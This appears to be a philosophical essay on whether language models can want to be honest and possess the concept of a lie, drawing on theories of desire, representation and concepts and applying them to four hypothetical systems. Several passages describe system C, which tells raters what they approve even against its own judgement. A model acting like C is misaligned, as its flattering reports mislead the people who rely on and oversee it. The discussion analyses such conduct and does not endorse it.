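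Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine, and two products have the same name. Asking which one the user means earns no reward, but the correct answer that follows earns a reward of 10. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the chatbot corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time, its estimate for asking stays at 0, but its estimate for giving the correct answer rises to 5. The next time it asks, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for asking rises to 2.25, and it has begun to value the question for what it leads to.

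Developers usually train chatbots with other reinforcement methods, but these can also pass credit back from a final reward to the words that led to it. By Butlin's standard, a model trained only to predict the next token would not be an agent, but one also trained with rewards for whole responses might be. Butlin (2023) goes further and argues that reinforcement learners can act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search ahead.

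This does not yet amount to wanting to be honest, because the chatbot in the example could be trying to give the correct dose or to get a high score.

### Schroeder's reward theory

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder made representation part of the definition of desire. According to his theory, to desire that P is to use representations of P to drive reward-based learning. The theory concerns intrinsic desires, which are desires for something at least partly for its own sake.

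1. Nora can represent that she is drinking tea.
2. When she does, her reward system treats this as a reward.
3. It sends out a learning signal, which depends on how the reward compares with what it expected.
4. The signal unconsciously changes her later tendencies, for example making her more likely to go to that cupboard again.

Schroeder thought we should discover what desires are by studying the brain, much as chemists discovered what water is by studying water. He argued that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the action, pleasure and attention that usually go with desire. Carolyn Morillo also thought this system was central, but she identified its activity with pleasure, while Schroeder considered pleasure one of its effects. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting on the reward system, and rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy tastes,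 which favours Schroeder's view.

His theory also explains why a desire can have weak effects without being weak. A sleepy father may do less for his child than he would when wide awake, but he doesn't care about the child any less. If desire is a matter of learning, its strength can stay the same while its influence on behaviour changes.

The less attractive consequence is that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still want a sunny day, if it represented sunny days and learned from them in the right way. Critics find this hard to believe because we ordinarily think that desires move us and affect how we feel. Schroeder has to say that the ordinary idea of desire refers to a real kind of state but is wrong about what is essential to it.

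### Models that no longer learn

The reward theory is hard to apply to a typical language model because the reward during training came from outside the model, from human raters or another program. If a rater represented an answer as honest and rewarded it, the rater's representation of honesty drove the learning. The model might also have represented the answer as honest, but that representation played no part in computing the reward. Strictly applied, the theory may therefore imply that the desire belongs to the rater, or to the rater and the model together.

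Once training ends, the model's weights stop changing, so nothing drives this kind of learning. On a strict reading, the model then has no intrinsic desires. This seems wrong as a general rule, since Nora would surely still want tea if a drug stopped her from learning for an afternoon. Schroeder could reply that her reward system would still treat tea as a reward and that the drug only blocked the effect. But that reply doesn't apply to a model that never had a reward system of its own.

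Models can still learn within a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model often does better after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although its weights stay the same. They use this to answer the objection that models can't have beliefs because they can't revise them. This learning is less useful as support for the reward theory, because learning from examples differs from learning from reward. Supporting the theory would require evidence that a model treats its own honesty as a reward during the conversation and changes its behaviour as a result.

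A revised version of the theory may help more. In the original version, the reward system treats P as a reward when the agent receives it. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, proposes instead that to desire P is, roughly, for the reward system to expect that P will be rewarding. Such an expectation can persist after learning ends. If a trained model still represented honest answers as likely to be rewarded, and this affected what it said, it would come closer to wanting to be honest. But C makes this kind of prediction about approved answers, so the revised theory would fit C more easily than D. Also, in some common training methods, a separate network predicts the rewards, and the developers discard it after training.

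### Whether language models represent anything

Every version of the view assumes that the system can represent things. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can, because they meet the conditions set by the main theories of representation. Some theories require more than a state carrying information that the system uses. They may also require the state to take part in sensible reasoning, relations among such states to mirror relations among the things they stand for, or a process like natural selection to have favoured the state for what it tracks.

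Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on written lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes trained on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The probes might have computed the board from a record of the moves, so the researchers also edited the activations to represent a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. The model did equally well in games with an opening that the researchers had left out of its training.

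After seeing examples that involved only north and east, GPT-3 could answer questions about south and west, which suggests that its states for the four directions had the same structure as the directions themselves. Unlike mutations, the changes that training makes to a model's weights are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference from natural selection doesn't affect whether the resulting states have functions.

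Some researchers think that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules, which Goldstein and Levinstein concede may make it look less psychological. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that sharing structure with something is not enough to represent it, because almost any two things share some structure. The system must use the shared structure in a way that explains its success, as a rat may use cells that mirror the layout of its surroundings to plan a route. Without evidence that a model does this, its states for colour words might reflect only how people use the words, not the colours.

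This problem is less serious for honesty than for harm. A model that handles only text has direct contact with its own answers but not with injuries. To represent a mismatch between an answer and what the model holds true, it needs to compare two things inside itself.

It can also be hard to tell what such a state represents. In training, the answers that were mismatches were also the ones that would have displeased the raters, so the history of B's check may not settle whether it detects mismatches or answers that would displease raters. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that the function of a state inside an AI system depends on what people design, deploy or use the system to do. The ancient Romans didn't know about the minerals that made their concrete durable in seawater, but those minerals still had a function, because they contributed to what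 the concrete was for. Similarly, if a company deploys B to give truthful answers, and the check contributes to this by detecting mismatches, then the check represents mismatches.

This may suit researchers who want to predict how a system will fail, but it is harder to combine with the argument from explanation. If another company deployed the same model to please its customers, the check might represent something else, even though nothing inside the model had changed. Content that depends on the owner's plans doesn't seem to cause the model's answers.

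Even a clear representation of honesty would not be enough for a desire if a model had no stable aims. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two explanations for why a model's answers change so much with the prompt. Each conversation may involve a different agent with its own desires, or the model may have a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. In the second case, the model would be much like C.

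*Desire homuncularism* argues that rich desires must be built out of simpler desires in an agent's parts. A company whose only aim is profit could in principle be satisfied by false numbers in a spreadsheet, whereas falsely satisfying a volunteer club would require deceiving each member about something different. Language models may represent the world in detail but have aims as thin as the company's, which would be a reason to doubt that those aims are real desires. The comparison is suggestive, but it is better support for the idea that an agent with distributed aims is harder to fool than for the idea that a single aim isn't a real desire.

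### Desire as seeing something as good

According to another group of theories, wanting something means seeing it as good. This would explain why desires make our actions intelligible to us. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he passes, although he sees nothing good about doing so and doesn't want to hear anything. The man has an urge, but it gives him no reason to turn on the radios. A system that was merely disposed to avoid lies might be in the same position.

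A person can see something as good without believing that it is good. Hawkins gives an example in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*. Frances, a young badger in a children's book, likes to take the same number of bites of everything in her lunch so that it all "comes out even". She doesn't believe that this has any value, but it strikes her as a good thing to do, much as a straight stick looks bent in water to someone who knows that it is straight.

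The usual objection is that rats and small children want things although they have no concept of the good. David Velleman pointed out that we seem to teach children the word "good" by building on desires they already have.

Hawkins replies that something can seem good to a child who doesn't yet have the concept of the good. Infants look surprised when one solid object appears to pass through another, which suggests that they are sensitive to how objects behave before they can reason about them. Hawkins suggests that a child may similarly feel that reaching for something is the right response to it, and that this feeling would be a simple forerunner of the concept. *Pleasure and Desire* makes a related proposal, that pleasure represents what is adaptively valuable for an animal, although not under that description, and that it can do so unconsciously.

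These replies make the theory more plausible for animals than for AI systems. Hawkins appeals to feelings, which a language model may not have. An unconscious signal of value would be easier to find in a machine, and in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what features a state must have to represent something as good or bad. On this theory, a system that wants honesty must represent honesty and represent it as good. B's check may represent honesty, but it doesn't represent honesty as good unless discarding an answer is itself a way of treating that answer as bad.

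### The dispositionalist reply

Dispositionalists can accept that Nora has a representation of tea and that it helps send her to the cupboard. They deny that wanting tea consists in having that representation. A pendulum explains how a grandfather clock keeps time, but other clocks keep time without one. Similarly, a representation may be only one of the things that can give an agent the dispositions that make up a desire.

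They would reject the second step of the argument from explanation. We can explain why a glass broke by saying that it was fragile, although no part of the glass stands for breaking. The glass broke because of the bonds between its molecules, and "fragile" describes what those bonds tend to lead to. Likewise, when we say that a system told the truth because it wanted to be honest, we may be describing what its internal arrangement tends to bring about, without claiming that any part of it stands for honesty.

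Defenders of representation can answer that desires explain more than fragility does. Fragile things break when something strikes them, but an agent that wants something finds different ways to get it in different circumstances. To do this, it has to keep track of whether it is succeeding, and it is hard to see how it could do that without representing what it wants. This is a good argument about real systems but a less convincing one about what desire is, because Block's machine would adjust its replies just as flexibly without keeping track of anything.

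Nobody could build Block's machine, so both sides can expect a real system that stays honest in unfamiliar situations to contain some state that tracks honesty. They would disagree about whether that state is evidence of a desire to be honest or part of what constitutes the desire.

### What the view implies for A, B, C and D

On any version of this view, A lacks even the thin desire to be honest that a dispositionalist might allow it. It may represent Paris and France, but it represents nothing about its own statements.

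C represents both lying and approval, but only approval guides its choices, so at most it wants to avoid lies as a means to approval. D represents lying, and this representation determines which answers it rejects, so on Fodor's version it wants not to lie. Dretske would also require that D's classification came to control its answers because it picked out lies. On the strict version of the reward theory, even D wants nothing once its training is over, but this seems to be a better reason to doubt that version than to doubt that D wants not to lie.

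B is the difficult case. Its check represents a mismatch between an answer and what B holds true, and it can be wrong, as when a fault makes it pass a false sentence. On a strict reading of Fodor, the check gives B only a belief about the answer. B would also need a state that represents matching answers as its aim. It may have no such state, and may just be built to discard whatever fails the check. A less demanding version would count the check itself as representing the aim, because B uses it to tell whether its answers are as they should be. B would then want its answers to match what it holds true. It could want this without having the concept of a lie, because a desire can represent its object without involving a concept of it.

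## What having the concept of a lie requires

C and D have the concept of a lie. B doesn't, although it can tell when an answer conflicts with what it holds true. Explaining this difference requires an account of what it takes to have a concept, and philosophers disagree about that. Some accounts are so strict that they imply animals and infants have no concepts, while others would attribute the concept of a lie to a child who calls honest mistakes lies.

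### What goes into a lie

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional definition of lying has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Pepp's *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think* quotes a version by the philosopher Don Fallis, in which the speaker must also intend the hearer to believe the claim because the speaker said it. If Tom tells Ann that a shop is shut, but relies entirely on a forged notice to convince her, he hasn't lied under Fallis's version.

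A system with the concept of a lie needs some grasp of assertion, belief and falsity. On most definitions, it also needs to understand the intention to change what someone else believes, which is an attitude about another attitude.

The classical view, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls it, is that having a concept means knowing its definition. To have the concept "bachelor", for example, is to know that a bachelor is an adult, unmarried male. But philosophers have found very few successful definitions, and they still disagree about whether a liar must intend to deceive. *Lying and Deception* considers the suggestion that, even if lying doesn't require this intention, the traditional definition, which includes it, captures the lies philosophers mainly care about. People on both sides of this debate have the concept of a lie, so knowing the correct definition can't be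 necessary. Reciting it isn't sufficient either, since someone could memorise it in a language he doesn't speak.

### Recombining the concept

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans argued that having a thought such as "the witness lied" is "the exercise of two separable capacities". One is the ability to think about the witness, which we could also use to think that the witness is late. The other is an understanding of what lying is, which we could also apply to the doctor. Anyone who can think that the witness lied and that the doctor is late can therefore also think that the doctor lied and that the witness is late. Philosophers call this the generality constraint.

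The constraint doesn't require a large stock of concepts. A child who has never heard of governments can't think that a government lied, but she meets it if she can apply "lied" to the people she knows about. She should also be able to think that her brother didn't lie, or that he would be lying if he blamed the dog.

However, meeting the constraint doesn't determine which concept someone has. Suppose a child calls anything her brother, her teacher or the weather forecaster says a "lie" if it turns out to be false. She can freely recombine her concept with others, but it may still be the concept of a falsehood. Having the concept of a lie requires something more.

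### Applying it to the right cases

Christopher Peacocke argues in *A Study of Concepts* (1992) that each concept has a possession condition, which states what a thinker must be able to do to have it. To have the concept "and", for example, you must find it compelling to infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and to infer each of these from "it is cold and wet". A possession condition for "lie" might have two parts.

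1. The thinker is willing to judge that someone lied when she learns that he asserted something he believed was false in order to deceive.
2. She withdraws the judgement if she learns that he believed what he said.

Someone who accuses George of lying about weapons of mass destruction should change her mind when she discovers that he believed in them. If she sees no reason to, she is using a different concept. (Philosophers who don't require an intention to deceive would leave out "in order to deceive".)

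Peacocke also has a test for telling concepts apart, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) quotes. Two concepts are different if replacing one with the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. "Every lie is a lie" is uninformative, but "every lie is something the speaker believes is false" might inform the child who thought that lies only had to be false. So the concept of a lie would differ from the concept of a statement that its speaker believes is false, even if both applied to exactly the same statements.

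Jerry Fodor thought this approach was mistaken. In *Concepts* (1998) he argued that a concept is an inner symbol that gets its content from its causal connection to things in the world, not from its connections to other concepts. This extends a point Saul Kripke made about names. The only thing many people know about Kurt Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. If he had stolen the discovery, they would still be talking about Gödel when they used his name, and what they said about him would be false. Similarly, someone who believes that liars always blush can still be thinking about lies.

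Fodor had to explain why a symbol that honest mistakes sometimes trigger means "lie" and not "lie or honest mistake". He answered that mistakes trigger the symbol only because lies do. If lies stopped triggering it, mistakes would too, but lies would still trigger it if the thinker learned to recognise mistakes.

This works less neatly for lies than for dogs, because lies don't look or sound different from other statements. A statement is a lie because of what is in the speaker's mind, so lies can only trigger the symbol reliably in someone who can work out what speakers believe. Fodor allowed a thinker's beliefs to help connect a symbol to what it represents, as long as the symbol's content didn't depend on which beliefs they were. In practice, though, a system that met his condition for "lie" would probably meet much of Peacocke's.

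Fodor explained having the concept of a dog as being able to think about dogs. Byrne (2021), in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, points out that this doesn't guarantee that there is such an item as the concept. "Having the concept" may be an idiom, like doing something for Jerry's sake, which doesn't involve an object called a sake. When we look for the concept of a lie inside a neural network, we should therefore keep in mind that the network might be able to think about lies without having any single state we could identify as the concept.

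### Drawing the right inferences

Robert Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that having a concept requires knowing what would justify applying it and what follows from applying it. A thermometer responds reliably to the cold, but it can't conclude that the pond may freeze. A person who says that a witness lied has committed herself to the claim that he didn't believe his testimony. She can't then call it an honest mistake, and she owes us a reason for the accusation if we ask for one.

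It is hard to say which inferences matter. Suppose Ana thinks all lies are wrong and Ben thinks white lies are fine. If every inference counts, they have different concepts and aren't really disagreeing about lying. Brandom's defenders could say that only central inferences count, such as the one from "he lied" to "he didn't believe it", but they would then need a way to tell which inferences are central.

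*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) applies Brandom's theory to language models. The theory starts from the norms for using words rather than from mental content, so we can apply it without first deciding whether models have minds. The paper also proposes a consensus theory of truth for models, based partly on training with human ratings.

Defining "false" as "contrary to the consensus" fits badly with the concept of a lie. Suppose an employee believes his manager is on holiday, while everyone else in the office agrees that she is ill. If he tells a client that she is ill, he is lying. Under this definition, though, he wouldn't believe that his statement was false, so he wouldn't be lying. A system that understood falsity this way couldn't recognise a lie that everyone else accepted.

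### Borrowing the concept from other people

In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge described a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis only affects joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge thought that the patient had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some other condition that he called by that name. If doctors had always used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh as well, the patient could have been exactly the same internally but had a different concept. His concept therefore depends partly on how other people use the word.

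The child who calls honest mistakes lies is in a similar position. She fails the second part of the possession condition, but if she accepts her parents' corrections, Burge could say that she had the concept of a lie all along and misunderstood it. This seems a natural description of how children learn. But a concept that depends on other people's corrections is not much use when there is nobody to ask. Until someone corrects her, she may accuse people of lying whenever they get something wrong.

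Language models learn the word "lie" from people, so perhaps they can borrow the concept too. Millière and Buckner discuss Emma Borg's (2025) proposal that a model's words have their ordinary meanings because the model defers to the community it learned them from. One objection is that a model may not intend anything, whereas Burge's patient intends to use "arthritis" as doctors do. Steffen Koch (2025) replies that a model's design can replace this intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Koch was discussing names and words for natural kinds, but his reply could also apply to "lie".

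A model would have to resist some users' corrections to have the concept of a lie in the way Burge describes, by deferring to its community's use of the word. If it agrees with one user that honest mistakes are lies, and with the next that they aren't, it is deferring to whoever spoke last.

### Representing without concepts

The accounts so far concern thoughts. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), a person or animal can be in a state that represents the world without having the concepts we would use to say what that state represents. For instance, early visual processing registers zero-crossings, which mark sharp changes in brightness across an image, even though most people who can see have never heard of them.

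Unconscious states can require concepts. Someone can believe that the Earth revolves around the Sun without consciously thinking about it, but she still needs the concepts of the Earth and the Sun. She doesn't need the concept of a zero-crossing for her visual system to register one, because the states that register zero-crossings are cut off from her beliefs. She can't use them to draw conclusions about anything else, and nothing she learns about optics will change them. John McDowell thinks such states only behave as if they represented something, but this conflicts with how cognitive scientists usually explain vision.

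Infants are a more controversial example. They are surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another, which Renée Baillargeon tested in 1987 with a rotating screen. Elizabeth Spelke thinks this surprise is evidence that infants have a simple concept of an object. Others think the expectation behind it belongs to a specialised system that infants can't use for anything else. If so, the expectation fails Evans's constraint, and infants represent objects without having the concept of an object.

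The debate about animals has a similar structure. Donald Davidson, who thought that belief requires the concept of belief, also asked what a dog believes when we say it knows its master is home. If the master is Mr. Smith, does the dog know that Mr. Smith is home? Davidson thought we had no real idea how to settle this. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, argued that those who say animals obviously have beliefs and those who say they obviously don't are both wrong. Knowing more about animals wouldn't settle the matter, because the question is whether our concept of belief properly applies to them. A dog that digs up a bone, for example, knows nothing about skeletons and might be equally happy with a convincing imitation. It seems wrong to say that the dog believes it has found a bone, and there may be no English word for what it does believe.

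José Luis Bermúdez responded differently, arguing that we need representations to explain what creatures without language do, and that these representations can be nonconceptual. Peacocke denied that a creature with no concepts could represent anything in this way. Bermúdez's argument didn't convince him, but he later changed his mind. Some birds provide good evidence that animals represent things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, caching birds may have to recover more than 10,000 stores of food in a season. They retrieve perishable food first, and birds that have stolen from others will move their own food if another bird saw them hide it. This is much more than a thermometer can do, and many philosophers conclude that the birds have concepts of foods and places.

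Roskies, in *Enzo and Me*, rejects the idea that only humans have conceptual experience and that this makes their minds different in kind from those of animals. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, observe that the dispute about animals has come mainly from disagreement about what belief is. The same disagreement is probably behind much of the dispute about AI systems.

The idea of nonconceptual representation lets us say that B represents a mismatch without having the concept of a lie. B's check works like the early stages of vision, since it does one job and nothing else in B can use the result. We can describe the check as detecting answers that conflict with what B holds true, although B has no concept of an answer or of holding something true. Stich's worry applies here too, because this description may suggest more understanding than B has. It is still useful if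 we can use it to tell when the check has made a mistake.

It is less clear that a desire could be nonconceptual. Beliefs and desires are the standard examples of states that require concepts, and some philosophers think this requirement is what separates them from perception. If these philosophers are right, B could detect mismatches without being able to want its answers to match.

### Language models and game-playing networks

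A network that has learned only to play a game has nothing like the concept of a lie. Othello-GPT has states that represent squares on the board, but it can use them only to predict moves. It can't represent a player as believing anything, or a move as a claim that might be false. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself. A bluff is meant to mislead, but Pluribus couldn't have thought that a witness was bluffing, or inferred that a player who bluffs doesn't believe his hand is strong.

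A language model can do what these systems can't. It can define a lie and explain the dispute over whether lying requires an intention to deceive. It can infer from "the witness lied" that the witness didn't believe his testimony. It can also write about a lying doctor, a lying government or a spoon that lied to a fork, so it seems to satisfy Evans's constraint easily.

But a model that has read trillions of words may have seen many of these combinations before, so researchers train models on artificial datasets that leave some out. For example, a word may appear only as the subject of a sentence in training and then as the object in the test. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are nearly perfect at this. In a 2022 study, transformers failed almost completely when the test required new grammatical structures, such as phrases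 nested more deeply than in training. Later research found that accidental features of the tests caused some of this failure, and the models did much better without them. Putting a familiar word in a new place is closer to what Evans had in mind than producing a new structure, so these results are fairly good evidence that such networks can meet his constraint. They don't show that a model has the right concept, since the child who calls mistakes "lies" would also pass.

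Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested whether language models can infer a concept from a description. They gave LLaMA3-70B examples of descriptions paired with words, then asked it for the word that matched a new description. It gave exactly the right word about 80% of the time with one example and about 89% with 24.

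To test whether the model was just looking up words, Xu and colleagues gave it a misleading example that paired the description being tested with a meaningless label. The model copied the label when this was the only example, but increasingly gave the right answer instead as they added correct examples of other words. The model's representations also predicted people's judgements of how similar two words are, with a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method. This suggests that the model organises concepts partly by how they relate to one another, as people do.

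Most of the tests used everyday objects, although the results held up on a wider range of words. Finding the word for a description is also the easiest part of understanding lying. It is harder to read a story in which someone says something false and work out whether she believed it. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have matched people on tests of what characters in stories believe, but that small changes to such tests have caused failures. In one of Tomer Ullman's variants from 2023, a character looked at a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model predicted that she would believe the label. That model is now several generations old, but the example shows that a good test of the concept of a lie would need unfamiliar cases where the obvious cue suggests one belief and the speaker holds another.

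### The objection that models only know words

Some critics think no amount of success with text would be enough. Stevan Harnad (1990) compared a system that learns only from symbols to someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language. Each definition leads only to more words, never to the things they stand for. A model might therefore know everything people write about lies without knowing what a lie is. Murray Shanahan, whom Arai and Tsugawa quote, says that a model "has no notion of truth or falsehood" because it can't use these concepts in anything like the way we do. If he is right, models can't have the concept of a lie, because falsity is part of that concept.

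One reply is that if words refer to things because of their history, as Kripke thought, models may inherit the connection between words and things from the people who wrote their training data. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue instead that a concept's meaning comes from its place among other concepts. We can't point to justice, and there are no perpetual motion machines, but both terms are meaningful. People also learn some concepts mainly through words. They get the concept of purgatory, for example, from books, stories and sermons rather than from experience.

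The reply from conceptual roles faces two objections. Ned Block, who developed a theory of this kind, thought that a concept's role must include its connections to perception and action, so patterns among words may not be enough. Models may also reproduce the patterns that inferences leave in text without making the inferences.

The objection is less convincing for lying than it would be for the colour red. People usually lie in words, so a model's training data contains actual lies as well as descriptions of them. The text rarely tells the model what the speaker really believed, but people can't observe this either and have to infer it from what the speaker said, knew and stood to gain. A trial transcript can contain all of this, so a juror who had only the transcript could still conclude that a witness lied. Nobody would say she lacked the concept of a lie because she hadn't seen his face.

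### Whether moral concepts require feelings

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues against another objection, that moral concepts require consciousness. Semler says that having a concept is roughly being able to use it accurately and appropriately, and accepts that this may require demanding abilities such as those in Evans's constraint. Having moral concepts plausibly also requires telling moral rules from mere conventions. None of this obviously requires feelings. A person can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any, as long as she knows that it is rough.

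Pain is a harder case because someone who has never felt it doesn't know what it is like. But Semler points out that we also have a concept of pain that we apply to other people. A system with only this concept could know that people want to avoid pain, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for moral purposes.

Semler's main opponent is Raffaele Rodogno, who compares moral wrongness to the colour red. Suppose a blind woman has a device that gives her the frequency of light reflected by anything she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colours that sighted people make, but Rodogno thinks she can't grasp why some colours seem calming, because that depends on how they look. In the same way, he thinks, nobody can fully grasp wrongness without moral emotions. Semler replies that this sets the standard too high. The woman can learn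 that blue calms people and even study why, and it would be strange to say she lacks the concept of red entirely.

Semler also appeals to a philosophical zombie, an imagined being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. It would use the word "wrong" exactly as we do, but someone who thinks that feelings are part of the concept will say that the zombie only appears to have it. The example of the blind woman is better evidence, since it doesn't assume that using a word correctly is enough to have the concept.

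The concept of a lie needs this defence less than the concept of harm does. A conflict between what someone says and what they believe doesn't feel like anything in particular, and a person can classify a statement as a lie before deciding whether it was wrong. Feelings may matter more for understanding why people mind being lied to.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* that existing language models have moral concepts, which Semler doesn't claim. On their theory, a concept consists of the relations through which some experiences pick out others, and for a language model these experiences are tokens. Models learn such relations from human text, so Pock and colleagues conclude that even a model without any training in human preferences grasps morality "in concept". But their definition is too permissive, because a model that had learned which words tend to go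 with "lie" would have the concept of a lie even if it couldn't tell a lie from a mistake. Even if we accept their conclusion, a model could grasp a moral concept without being motivated by it.

### Which of the four systems has the concept

A doesn't have the concept on any of these accounts, even though it might output a good stored definition if someone asked it what a lie is. The words could have their ordinary meanings, because they came from people, but a printed dictionary also contains a meaningful definition of lying without having the concept.

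B also fails, for a different reason on each account. It can apply its check to its own candidate answers, but not to what a witness says or to something it said yesterday, so it doesn't meet Evans's constraint. It discards an actor's line even though the actor isn't trying to deceive anyone, so it doesn't meet Peacocke's condition. Fodor's account requires that the actor's line trigger the check only because lies do, but both trigger it because they don't match what B holds true. For Brandom, B is like the thermometer, since nothing follows from a mismatch except that B discards the answer. B doesn't have the concept on Burge's account either, because it has no word for lying whose use other people could correct.

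C has the concept on every account, but its conversation is poor evidence of this. If its raters thought actors were liars, C would say so too, even though it knows they aren't. Peacocke's condition concerns what a thinker judges, so C can meet it while saying the opposite of what it judges. Brandom's account is harder to apply because it concerns the reasons people give and accept in public. C is very good at giving reasons its raters accept, and an inferentialist would have to decide whether that is mastery of the concept or only skill at predicting what others will count as mastery.

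D also has the concept, though the accounts differ on which concept it is. Imagine two versions of D, one that has learned the traditional definition and one that has learned the definition that doesn't require an intention to deceive. A user asks each to assert that Paris is in Spain, and adds that he won't believe it. The first version may agree, because it doesn't expect to deceive him, while the second refuses because it considers the assertion a lie. On Peacocke's account, the two versions may have different concepts, while on Burge's they could share one concept that at least one of them misunderstands.

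## Wanting what is honest without thinking of it as honest

A system without the concept of a lie can't want to avoid lies under that description. It might still want what is honest in another sense, because the sentence "she wants to do what is honest" has three readings. Philosophers writing about moral motivation have mostly noticed only two of them, and the third is the most promising for B.

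### Three readings of one sentence

Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, uses a burger example to explain the readings. Suppose a Big Kahuna burger is any burger with a slice of pineapple and yellow hibiscus sauce. "Jules wants to eat a Big Kahuna burger" could then be true in any of these situations.

- Jules sees a burger on the counter and wants that one. It is a Big Kahuna burger, but he doesn't know that. Philosophers call this the specific *de re* reading.
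- Jules has heard of Big Kahuna burgers and wants to try one. He has no particular burger in mind, but he thinks of what he wants as a Big Kahuna burger. This is the *de dicto* reading.
- Jules once ate a Big Kahuna burger without learning its name, and he now craves any burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce. He has no particular burger in mind, and he doesn't think of what he wants as a Big Kahuna burger. This is the nonspecific reading, which Howard takes from the linguist Janet Fodor (not Jerry Fodor, who proposed the inner sentences).

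The same is true of honesty. Suppose Rosa is selling her car. She may want to tell a buyer about the worn brakes because she likes talking about brakes, and telling him happens to be honest. Or she may want to do whatever is honest, and think of it as honest. Or she may want to tell buyers what she believes and not give them false impressions. In that last case she wants to do the kind of thing that is honest, without thinking of it as honesty.

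Howard proposes a condition for when someone wants things of a certain kind in this last way. It has two parts.

1. Things belong to the kind because they have some feature F.
2. The agent wants anything that has F, because it has F.

For Big Kahuna burgers, F is the combination of pineapple and hibiscus sauce. "Anything" allows for ordinary exceptions, such as a burger that someone has dropped on the floor. Jules needn't have any beliefs about hibiscus sauce. He may think only that the burger is tasty, as long as the pineapple and the sauce explain why he wants it.

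The "because" in the second part makes Howard's condition stricter than Stalnaker's definition of desire. Under Stalnaker's definition, two descriptions of the same possible situations describe the same desire. A triangle is equilateral because its sides are equal, but no triangle could have equal sides without equal angles, or equal angles without equal sides. Someone who collects triangles for their equal angles therefore wants equilateral triangles on Stalnaker's account. She doesn't meet Howard's condition, because equal angles aren't what make a triangle equilateral.

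Howard admits this condition is controversial. He assumes that what someone wants can depend on which of two inseparable features attracts them, and he says a closer study of such sentences might prove him wrong. But without some assumption of this kind, it is hard to say what was missing when a system did the honest thing for an irrelevant reason.

### Whether it is good to want rightness as such

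The readings matter in ethics because philosophers disagree about what a good person wants. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith discussed how people's motivation usually follows their moral judgements. Someone who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong, for example, will often lose some of her motivation to eat it. Smith argued, as Bosco (2025) explains in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, that philosophers who think a moral judgement motivates only with the help of a separate desire have to credit good people with a desire to do whatever is right. He called such a desire "a fetish or moral vice", as quoted in Johnson King's *Trying to Act Rightly*.

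Smith supported this with an example that Bernard Williams made famous. A man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. If he saves his wife only after working out that morality permits it, he has had "one thought too many", because it should have been enough that his wife was drowning. Smith worried that people who want above all to do what is right will care about their families, their promises and other people's welfare only because morality requires it.

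Another argument is that rightness is the wrong sort of thing to want. Howard compares it to tallness, which marks a certain amount of height but has no height of its own. If calling an act right only marks that the reasons for it are strong enough, then someone who wants rightness itself wants the measure instead of what it measures. *Why De Dicto Desires Are Fetishistic* similarly argues that a fetish is an interest in something that doesn't deserve it, and that rightness doesn't deserve this kind of interest.

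Johnson King disagrees. She describes someone in a difficult situation who badly wants to do the right thing and wishes she knew what it was, and it is hard to see a vice in that. She also points out that the features Smith's side prefers, such as fairness, are not basic either. A policy may be fair because it distributes benefits on reasonable grounds, and it may do that by giving the most to those who need the most. If wanting rightness is a mistake because other features explain it, wanting fairness seems to be a mistake too.

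Smith's charge doesn't obviously apply to honesty, even if it is correct about rightness. Howard lists honesty, fairness and justice among the features that make acts right and deserve our concern for their own sake. So someone who wants to be honest, and thinks of it as honesty, already wants one of the things Smith thought good people should want.

A related worry does apply. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly discusses Madame Bovary, who sews clothes for the poor and sends wood to women in childbirth while recovering from the end of an affair, then loses interest when she finds another lover. Arpaly thinks Madame Bovary is in love with the romance of morality. Someone could also be in love with the romance of honesty, and confess her faults to everyone she meets without caring much whether they believe anything true.

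### The shopkeeper and Huckleberry Finn

Kant described a shopkeeper who treats his customers honestly because a reputation for honesty is good for business. When he wants to charge a child the normal price, he wants to do something that is in fact honest. But he would cheat the child if that were more profitable. So someone can want to do particular acts that happen to be honest without caring about honesty.

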